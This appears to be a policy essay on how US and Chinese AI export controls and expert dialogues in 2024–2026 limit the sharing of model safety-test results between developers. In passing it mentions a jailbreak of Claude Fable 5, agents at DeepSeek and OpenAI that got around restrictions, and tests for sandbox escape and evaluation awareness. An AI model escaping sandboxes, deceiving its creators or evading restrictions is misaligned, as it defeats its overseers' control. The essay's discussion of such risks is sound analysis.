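Engineers in the two countries could learn more from each other by exchanging test results directly than by reading published incident reports. In 2026, however, both governments began to apply export controls to AI models. Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad, and they can cover information as well as objects. In the United States, they can also apply domestically, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen there counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

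### The American order of June 2026

The US government first tried to control model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* describes a draft that would have kept the weights of the most advanced American models away from China and Russia. Officials argued that models trained with 10²⁶ computing operations would make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026).

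A year later the same administration imposed a much broader control on two models. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, which had come out days earlier. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

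Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon found a jailbreak that the government believed gave Fable's users the hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers this use of the powers novel. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. It had also never used the rule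 on military intelligence to restrict all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The controls lasted eighteen days. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, an article on a minor news site, reports that Anthropic agreed to notify the government of malicious use and to work with it on security for future models. The department kept the right to bring the controls back.

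A Chinese developer could see from this dispute that Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, but could not tell who was right. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of his concern. Reuters later obtained the letter and reported that he feared use by Chinese and Russian military intelligence, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). That explains whom the government was worried about, but not how much extra help the jailbreak gave an attacker. Anthropic reportedly added a safeguard before the controls ended, perhaps because it had come to take the jailbreak more seriously, or perhaps only because it wanted its products back on sale.

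### Blacklists, access bans and distillation

The United States can also restrict a Chinese company by name. In January 2025 it put Zhipu on the Entity List, which generally means anyone needs a licence to send the company American goods, software or unpublished technology. Americans can still read Zhipu's papers and download its models, but they might need a licence to send it an unpublished tool for testing a model's hacking ability, even if both sides wanted the tool only for safety.

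Anthropic's own policy bans Chinese-owned companies from using its models. Because the ban depends on ownership, a Chinese developer can't legitimately get around it by opening an office in Singapore. The ban evidently doesn't prevent all access, since Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 records how often Claude Fable 5 refused its coding tasks. But a developer that had obtained access against Anthropic's terms would have good reason not to explain exactly how it ran such a test, and not to ask Anthropic about a surprising result.

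By 24 July the US government was making a more serious accusation against Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, wrote that the company had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation of American models, which means training its own models on their outputs. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, notes that Dean Ball of OpenAI and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert both doubted that distillation was as important as the government implied. They questioned how much of K3's quality copying could explain, which is a separate issue from whether Moonshot copied at all.

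The accusation of distillation also makes safety testing riskier for Chinese developers. To test an American model's safeguards, a Chinese developer would send it thousands of prompts and save the answers, and distillation involves the same steps. The American company would have trouble telling from its records which one the developer was doing. A Chinese developer that sincerely wanted to know how Claude handles dangerous requests might therefore decide not to run the test.

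### How the Chinese rules took shape

China was considering its own controls at the same time. Officials had been holding closed-door talks since June about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The talks included the Commerce Ministry's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and the state planning agency also took part.

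One idea was to make the theft or leak of Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law of 2015, according to a summary of Reuters' reporting by the intelligence firm RANE. Such an offence could affect conversations about safety as well as industrial espionage, because a Chinese engineer who described an internal test to a foreign colleague might fear that a prosecutor would call it a leak. But the idea came from unnamed sources, and officials were still discussing what the restrictions would cover. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* adds that the limits might apply only to future models and might never come into force.

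Xi Jinping gave the companies some reassurance on 17 July, when he urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026).

The companies seem to have objected to parts of the plan, with some success. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) relays a Chinese state media account in which two Beijing lawyers compare the October proposal with a draft from several months earlier. They said the ministries had adjusted some technical criteria and accepted several of the companies' suggestions, though state media had an interest in making the ministries look responsive. It would help an American developer to know whether the companies wanted, for example, more freedom to share safety tests or just less paperwork, but the account doesn't specify their objections.

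### The October proposal

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Science Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. They would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other seventeen. The restricted group includes the core technology of any model that meets one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it
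- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No Chinese model had met the computing condition by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about a fifth of the required computing. But four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters. Oddly, the ranking condition means a developer could bring its model under the controls by making it one of the ten safest in the world.

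The treatment of a covered model depends on what crosses the border.

| What a Chinese developer shares abroad | Treatment in the October proposal |
|---|---|
| Papers and weights that are already public | No control |
| Answers from a model it runs itself, through an app or online interface | No control |
| New open weights | Automatic licence |
| Unreleased weights, key checkpoints (saved versions from training) or source code | Licence, automatic for some joint research |
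| AI that generates and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical systems | Ban |

The Commerce Ministry said, in a statement reproduced by ITHome, that exporters with an automatic licence could generally go ahead as soon as they had reported the export. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. He expects the ministry to use the system mainly for monitoring, but warns that the ministry could later use it to delay or block releases.

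The licences and bans were still proposals on 20 November, according to the law firm Akin in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). But a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on 16 October. It covers licensing a model's weights to a foreign user, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Exporters must state on the form who will receive the technology, what they will use it for and how secret it is. The Chinese government can therefore learn about an exchange with a foreign developer even if it doesn't stop the exchange.

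State media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing deals by 22 October, only six days after the announcement. DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, a system for running models efficiently, four days after the announcement, but Colville could not determine whether such a release would need a licence under the new rules.

### Two researchers compare a test

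Suppose a researcher at an American developer and one at Moonshot want to compare how good their companies' next models are at hacking. Each wants to know whether the other has found the same danger and what the other's company decided to do about it.

An American and a Chinese researcher can start by agreeing on a public test, because American export rules generally exclude published information, as does the Chinese proposal. The American researcher can also download Kimi K3 and check Moonshot's published scores, but the Chinese researcher can't download a closed American model to check its scores.

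Next they might exchange scores for the unreleased models. A score such as 54% contains no weights or code, so it is unlikely to count as controlled technology in either country, although a government could restrict a particular model, as Lutnick did in June. Their employers are more likely to object, because a competitor could use an early score to judge how fast the company is progressing.

To interpret the scores, the researchers would need transcripts showing how each model got them. One model may have found a clever attack while the other exploited a mistake in the test. These transcripts could contain working attack code. In American law, controlled "technology" includes information necessary for using a controlled item, according to Mayer Brown. If the model were under a control like June's, a cautious lawyer might decide that instructions for getting attacks out of it qualified. Transcripts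 aren't obviously on the Chinese list, but software that helps a model find security flaws could need a licence if it performed well enough.

Each researcher would learn the most by testing the other's unreleased model, preferably a version without trained refusals. Moonshot would probably need a licence to send one abroad. If the version were good enough at attacking critical systems, the proposed ban would apply instead. Colville lists escaping from sandboxes and self-replication among the abilities in the banned category, both of which researchers test for when they study loss of control. A Chinese developer would thus have the most trouble sharing the model that is of greatest interest to foreign safety researchers.

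The researchers could instead ask each other whether the results had made their companies consider a delay. The unilateralist's curse implies that even a reliable yes or no would help each company decide about its own release. Neither the June letter nor the October proposal appears to forbid the question, but the researchers might still avoid it. The American's lawyers would have little to gain from approving a conversation about hacking with a company that the White House had accused of theft. The Chinese researcher would have to consider the reported plan to punish leaks and the reported travel limits on AI staff.

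It is hard to know how often people hold back in this way, because conversations that never happen leave no record. The best-documented case of a rule affecting more people than it named is Anthropic's shutdown in June, when Americans lost access because of an order about foreigners. Greenberg Traurig then advised AI developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. Such checks could also cut off Chinese citizens who work for American developers and who may be best able to explain Chinese documents to their colleagues.

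The two researchers could avoid most of the legal trouble by publishing their results, because of the exemptions for public information. But then they could include only what they were willing to let criminals see. The exemptions make it legally simpler to tell everyone about a danger than to tell one trusted person at a rival company, even when telling one person would be much safer.

### The case for secrecy

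Both governments have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. An attacker can use a report on a jailbreak to repeat it, and a biology test can reveal which steps in making a pathogen a model explains correctly. Even a summary can help criminals. The US government's published assessment of GLM-5.2 reveals that the model never refused when testers asked for attacks step by step. The government presumably published this because defenders needed to know it too.

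The Chinese Commerce Ministry makes a similar argument. It warned that non-state actors or "malicious entities" could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and said that export controls would keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) includes parts of the statement in English. In the same statement, the ministry proposed working with other countries on loss of control, so it seems to regard secrecy and cooperation as compatible.

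These arguments are much stronger for hiding attack methods than for hiding conclusions. An attacker gains very little from learning that Moonshot considers a model too dangerous to publish, while another developer could gain a lot. A company could share that conclusion, the name of the test and a rough score, and keep the transcripts private.

The controls also protect commercial interests. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that the Chinese list includes chip design and the management of large computing clusters, which it says carry no risk of misuse. It suggests that the government may want leverage over the technology and be using safety as a justification. The American complaint about distillation was that Moonshot had stolen valuable technology. Neither government has distinguished between evidence it withholds to prevent attacks and evidence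 it withholds to protect its companies from competitors, so a developer that can't get a test result from the other country doesn't know which reason applies.

### Why release dates now reveal less

Export controls make developers' actions, as well as their documents, harder to interpret. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. OpenAI complied, but said it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default". Without that comment, a Chinese developer might have thought OpenAI limited the release because it was worried about the model.

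American developers will have the same problem with Chinese releases. If an automatic licence for technology takes as long as one for goods, a Chinese company will wait about two weeks before it can publish the weights of a covered model. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 for about that long and gave safety as the reason. An American developer who saw a similar delay under the new rules couldn't tell whether the company was testing the model or waiting for a licence.

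A quick release could also mislead. ChinaTalk notes that, because the proposal exempts anything already public, Chinese companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. A company that hurried for this reason might look unconcerned about risk even if it wanted more time for testing.

If China's Commerce Ministry refused a company a licence to export a model, American developers would lose their best evidence about that model, because they could not download it and test it without the company's filters. They would have to study it through the company's service, much as Chinese developers already do with American models.

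## Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and American experts

Researchers can meet and talk even when they can't safely exchange test results. Since 2019, Chinese and American experts have discussed AI privately in a series of unofficial meetings known as Track II dialogues. A developer could learn a lot about a rival's views at such a meeting, but only if someone from that rival attends.

### How a Track II dialogue works

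*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) defines Track II diplomacy as informal, unofficial contact between private citizens or groups. Track 1.5 dialogues are also unofficial but include some government officials. Think tanks and universities often convene the meetings, and foundations may pay for them. For example, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

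Each side in that dialogue chooses its own team. Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua side, says it draws on nearly thirty experts, not all of whom attend every meeting.

Organisers often forbid participants to attribute remarks. The best-known such rule, the Chatham House Rule, lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, attended several AI dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai in summer 2026. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she says people talk more candidly about sensitive issues when they don't have to reach a public consensus.

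Governments can use these meetings to try out an idea without committing to it. Sarah Beran, who worked on China at the White House at the time, told KPBS that after military talks between the two countries broke down in 2022, American officials used Track II dialogues to float ways of resuming them, then negotiated through formal channels. David Edelman, a former official on the Brookings team, says in *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government have no time for hundred-hour discussions and rely on outsiders for some of their ideas.

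There is no such established route into a company, so its executives have to hear about the discussion from an employee who attended or from scientists who visit them afterwards.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy held their first dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The teams meet in neutral countries, and met online during the pandemic. Colin Kahl, a former senior official at the US defence department, has led the American team.

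Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explained its methods at a public event recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The two teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, they exchanged memos on how they understood particular topics. Meserole thinks the most useful memos covered how AI systems fail. These memos showed that experts in both countries knew about such failures. If each country believes that the other doesn't know about them and won't guard against them, each has a reason to rush its own systems into use.

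The teams also discussed hypothetical accidents and later played war games, sometimes with Chinese and American participants on the same team. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the scenarios, deliberately left it unclear which country had caused the accident. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and she found that their choices showed which dangers each considered greatest. AI developers could also take turns proposing scenarios, since a company that won't publish its probability of a disaster might still be willing to describe the one it most wants to discuss.

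Both sides agreed that AI-enabled weapons should follow the laws of war and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Besides the glossary of AI terms, members of the two teams have written about governing military AI. Sisson, for example, wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

Participants also claim some credit for official diplomacy. In spring 2024 Ryan Hass and Kahl wrote that the teams had worked discreetly, in part to give the two governments the confidence to talk directly. The governments did so in Geneva that May. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who takes part in Track II talks on military AI, told KPBS that this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue".

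The order of events fits these claims, but they come from participants in the talks, and the two presidents might have endorsed the nuclear principle anyway. Some evidence also suggests that the experts' influence was limited. By February 2024 Brookings and Tsinghua had met nine times, yet Chinese officials in Geneva still dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic, according to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

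An American developer can learn less about Chinese companies from this dialogue. At the 2025 event, Hass said the Chinese team had seemed more sceptical about when, or even whether, anyone would build AGI. Dong Ting, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, attributed the difference partly to a Chinese tradition that treats learning as an endless accumulation of experience. She added that many Chinese companies concentrate on practical systems rather than AGI. That may be accurate for many companies, but it could mislead an American developer about Moonshot, which hopes to promote research on AGI, or Zhipu, which says it has a plan for keeping AGI under control.

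### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) cover the dangers that frontier developers worry about in public, including loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua convened the first meeting, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, joined them. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that supports the series, takes no money from companies' AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

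IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* gives the statement from each of the first four meetings and names the people who signed it.

| Date and place | What the signatories wanted | Signatories | From frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2023, Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance | 19 | None |
| 10–11 March 2024, Beijing | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | 24 | Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance |
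| 5–8 September 2024, Venice | International emergency plans, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verifying them | 31 | Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu; Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic |
| 22–25 July 2025, Shanghai | Mandatory safety tests, verifiable red lines, and systems that are safe by design | 32 | Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun, a Chinese developer; Sam Bowman |

At the first meeting, Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" AI systems, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. No current employee of a frontier developer signed the meeting's statement.

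### Who the signatories were

The four statements have 106 signatures from 58 different people. The next table counts each person once, by main job.

| Main job | People |
|---|---|
| Universities | 24 |
| Think tanks and non-profits, including China's CAICT | 12 |
| Research institutes, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory | 7 |
| Chinese frontier developers | 4 |
| American frontier developers | 1 |
| Public bodies and technical standards | 3 |
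| Former holders of high government office | 2 |
| Other companies | 2 |
| No job listed | 3 |

Five of the 58 signatories worked for a frontier developer. Four of them were Chinese: a chief executive, a chief scientist, a head of research and a co-founder. The fifth, Bowman, was a "Member of Technical Staff" at Anthropic. AI companies give that title to junior and senior researchers alike, so it is little evidence of his influence over releases. Nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

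The count is imperfect. A signature doesn't prove that someone attended, and people who attended may have declined to sign. A second list, on the website of the research group FAR.AI, adds two Venice signatories, Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song, neither from a developer. Some signatories are hard to classify because they have more than one role. Tang is also a professor at Tsinghua and Bowman at New York University, so either might have signed mainly as an academic. Dan Hendrycks runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety but also advises xAI. The organisers say that scientists met company executives in Beijing and Shanghai, but don't name the executives.

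Even allowing for these gaps, few people at any meeting could have said first-hand how a frontier developer judges risk. Because they are so few, a ban on attributing remarks protects them poorly. If a participant reported after the Venice meeting that "somebody at a Chinese developer" was worried about loss of control, anyone with the list of signatories would suspect Tang, so he would have good reason to speak more carefully than the professors.

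### What a signature reveals

The Chinese executives' signatures are still valuable evidence. Guest and Williams wrote in May 2024 that senior figures at American AI companies had repeatedly warned of catastrophic risks, but that they knew of fewer examples from Chinese companies. The Beijing signatories were among the examples they cited. Zhang Peng endorsed red lines against AI that replicates itself or deceives its creators, both loss-of-control risks. His endorsement is more direct evidence of concern than Zhipu's survey replies, which describe a team working on immediate product safety.

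But an American developer could not have predicted from Zhang's signature on the Beijing red lines what Zhipu would be willing to release. About two and a half years after he signed, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, having warned that the model was unexpectedly good at exploiting security flaws. On a strict reading, any model that helps people carry out cyberattacks crosses one of the red lines, while on a looser reading the model must make possible a serious attack that wasn't possible before. Zhang and a foreign signatory could therefore have sincerely agreed on the wording but disagreed about whether GLM-5.3 crossed the line.

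In both countries, a researcher's signature on a dialogue statement was a poor guide to their company's later policy. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which Tang signed in Venice, says frontier developers must show the authorities in their own countries that their systems won't cross red lines like those from the Beijing dialogue. Tang's company, Zhipu, may have done this privately, but it still had no published safety framework in spring 2026. Anthropic had one when Bowman signed the Shanghai statement, but seven months later it dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

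Most claims about the influence of these dialogues concern governments. Ya-Qin Zhang has said that many governments, including China's, used the IDAIS statements when writing policy, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The organisers report that Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm for the Beijing statement. After the Shanghai meeting, scientists presented their statement to senior executives of Chinese technology companies, but the organisers don't say how the executives responded.

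None of these accounts reports that a dialogue changed a company's decision. The closest case is the red-line guidance on open-weight models that Zhipu and Concordia AI published in November 2026, because Brian Tse of Concordia had signed the Shanghai statement. But Tse works with Chinese companies year-round and could have persuaded Zhipu without any international meeting. To show that a dialogue mattered, Zhipu would have to say what it had planned before the meeting and what it changed afterwards.

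### Are the participants typical?

People who accept an invitation to discuss AI safety probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. Suppose 20% of a company's senior staff are seriously worried about loss of control. If 60% of the worried staff would accept an invitation but only 10% of the others would, 60% of those who attend will be worried. A foreign participant who took them as typical would overestimate the share of worried senior staff by a factor of three.

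Organisers may add to this problem by leaving out people who think the whole subject is foolish, because a meeting is more likely to produce a joint statement without them. Readers of such a statement never learn who turned down an invitation, or who came and refused to sign.

Participants are selected, but they don't all agree. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams, for example, differed over AGI. If the same kind of people attend every year, a change in what they say is better evidence than what they said at the first meeting, because the original selection can't easily explain the change. Shanahan, for example, told KPBS that he was hearing Chinese participants say for the first time that AI was too important not to discuss, even though they felt behind in some areas. Xiao Qian writes that many experts on both sides share concerns about where AI is heading.

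Repeated contact has done much less to help people understand developers. Six people signed all four IDAIS statements, and none of them worked for a developer. Bowman was the only developer employee to sign twice. Zhipu's chief executive signed one statement and its chief scientist signed the next, so a foreign participant who noticed a difference between their views could not have told whether the company had changed its view or the two men had never agreed.

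### Permission to speak

Chinese participants may also need permission to take part. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed the importance of a "green light from the top in China" for official talks. It is less clear whether each person at an unofficial meeting needs similar approval, but many Chinese signatories work for state universities or institutes. If the reported limits on foreign travel by AI staff are accurate, company employees would have even more reason to ask first. An American listener then can't easily tell whether a Chinese expert who plays down loss of control is giving a personal opinion or staying within what the authorities allow.

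The Chinese authorities evidently let experts express some worry about loss of control, since Chinese experts with state jobs signed the Shanghai statement, which says that some AI systems already undermine their creators' safety efforts. But an engineer at DeepSeek may not be as free to speak as a professor at Tsinghua, because foreigners might treat the engineer's remarks as news about the company's next model.

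American companies restrict their employees too. Guest and Williams suggest that a developer may hesitate to send staff to a dialogue because the staff could reveal what it has achieved internally. Anthropic, for example, would have a commercial reason to stop a researcher from discussing an unreleased model in Shanghai, even if the researcher thought Chinese developers should know how the model had behaved.

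Politics can stop unofficial dialogues altogether. Xiao Qian said in 2025 that new sanctions made the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue harder, and some American participants told KPBS that the Trump administration had been less engaged than its predecessors. But the dialogues have survived such periods fairly well. They continued through more than two years without official AI talks, a gap that *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls remarkable.

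### What leaves the room

Confidentiality makes people more candid, but it also means fewer others can learn from what they say. If a Chinese researcher privately tells an American that her company released a model before finishing its safety tests, he can adjust his opinion of the company. But he can't name her to his own executives, who may reasonably give little weight to an unnamed source. Once he removes every detail that could identify her, they may learn only that some Chinese companies test less than they should, which they probably already believed.

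Participants can pass on general lessons more easily, especially when they change jobs. When Meserole left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, he took years of experience with Chinese experts to an organisation that works directly with American companies. But his lessons from the dialogue were mostly about military AI and came from academics and former officials.

Organisers could make private discussions more useful to outsiders by asking the same questions each year and publishing a summary of the anonymous answers. For instance, they could ask every participant from a developer whether a safety test had delayed a release in the past twelve months. This would only work with more developers than have taken part so far. If only one Chinese and one American company were present, each could work out the other's answer by subtracting its own from the total.

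### Can safety talks spread dangerous knowledge?

A discussion meant to reduce risk might help a rival build a more dangerous system. Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers. The method makes a model easier to steer, which helps with safety but also makes the model more useful to anyone who wants to misuse it. They also worry that participants might accidentally reveal how capable their country's systems are. An American who explains which hacking tests her company finds worth running may reveal roughly how good its models are at hacking.

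It is uncertain whether revealing capabilities makes an AI race more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which it does. In a later model, it does so only if a small lead greatly increases a developer's chance of building the new technology first. Both models treat a developer as a single rational actor, which is a doubtful assumption when its safety team and chief executive disagree. Guest and Williams consider the worry about national security better founded than the worry about racing.

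The experts' solution is to choose topics they can discuss without revealing unpublished details of a system, such as how to assess a model before release, how to red-team it, or which events might lead to a catastrophe. They can also share methods for testing whether a model could evade human oversight. These topics would cover much of what a developer wants to know about a rival's reasoning. For example, if a company can explain step by step how it checks its models for deception, it has probably done those checks.

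The restriction would still leave out the most useful part, the company's conclusions about its latest model. Even "we delayed it because of its hacking ability" reveals something about what the model can do, and a rival government might use that to decide where to spend money.

### Direct contact between companies

American companies have met Chinese experts without Chinese companies present. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Cohere held private talks in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. TodayHeadline's *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety*, which reproduces a Financial Times report, says the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings. The American, British and Chinese governments knew about them. ByteDance, Tencent and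 Baidu did not take part, and Google DeepMind was briefed but did not attend.

The Geneva meetings therefore gave the Chinese side a better view of American developers than the Americans got of Chinese ones. Someone from Tsinghua could ask an OpenAI employee directly what worried the company, while the OpenAI employee could ask only what Chinese academics thought or had heard from companies. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, so this second-hand knowledge might have been fairly reliable for Zhipu, but much less so for the other Chinese companies.

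The balance was different at IDAIS. Bowman and Tang both signed the Venice statement, which links Anthropic directly to Zhipu, and the Shanghai statement links Anthropic to StepFun. If the signatories attended in person, they could have talked over dinner, and Meserole considers such side conversations among the most powerful ways to build trust. But three days in Venice among about thirty people connect the two industries only weakly, and Anthropic is the only American frontier developer with an employee who signed any of the statements.

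Engineers might get further with a narrower subject. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by China Daily, suggests technical exchanges on how to test models that can detect when they are being tested and how to build sandboxes that contain them. DeepSeek and OpenAI have both had trouble with agents that get around restrictions. Their engineers could, without exchanging models or scores, compare which barriers failed. They could also ask how the other company responded, for example whether it stopped training or repaired the sandbox and continued.

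## Official talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

Governments can get information from AI developers that engineers at a rival developer can't. A regulator can order a company to hand over its test results, and a minister can ask a chief executive in private why a release is late. When American and Chinese officials discuss AI, each side could therefore tell the other much about how its own developers judge risk. Whether it does depends on which officials attend, what their country's developers have told them, and what they want from the other government.

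### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. By American accounts, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a more balanced Chinese team. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led it, instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI questions, but the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency and the internet regulator (the CAC) also took part. Chinese developers have to satisfy the CAC before they launch a model, so at least one agency in Geneva had some knowledge of their safety assessments.

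China called the talks "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and the United States called them "candid and constructive". The talks produced no joint statement or project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. In Geopolitechs' view, China treated the meeting mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

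If so, the Chinese team's interest in chips was evidence of the Foreign Ministry's priorities, and an American developer would have been wrong to infer from it that Chinese companies didn't care about loss of control. Two months earlier, Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines against AI that copies itself or deceives its creators.

AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with the agreement that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. The agreement was a real result, but AI companies don't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk until 2026.

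### From Beijing to New York

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to start a new AI dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. This would be awkward for Chinese developers that release open-weight models, because anyone can download them. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke more generally of checking the brakes before setting off. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor.

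In a television interview that Geopolitechs transcribes, Bessent also predicted a "big step function jump" in capability from OpenAI's next release and another from Google's Gemini a few months later. He presumably based this partly on what the companies had told him. He said everything they had done with the government so far was voluntary, so he may have known only what they chose to tell him. A Chinese developer could learn from the interview that stronger models were coming, but not how dangerous OpenAI or Google expected them to be.

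He expected the dialogue to begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. In Manhattan on 20 September, he proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the discussion did not cover chip export controls, which had been China's main complaint in Geneva.

Four days later the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The governments had already discussed AI in Geneva, so this was the first dialogue only within the trade talks. The state broadcaster CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) names Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as leading the two sides. Both men had come to negotiate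 tariffs and investment, and neither runs an agency that tests AI models.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), and each government published its own account of what the leaders had decided. The table takes the White House wording from Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's wording from The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

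| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the term as a name for AI in general, and apart from the vocabulary the two texts are very similar. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A developer who read the White House text that way might think that the channel was for accidents with machines that nobody has built, and that both presidents expected such machines soon.

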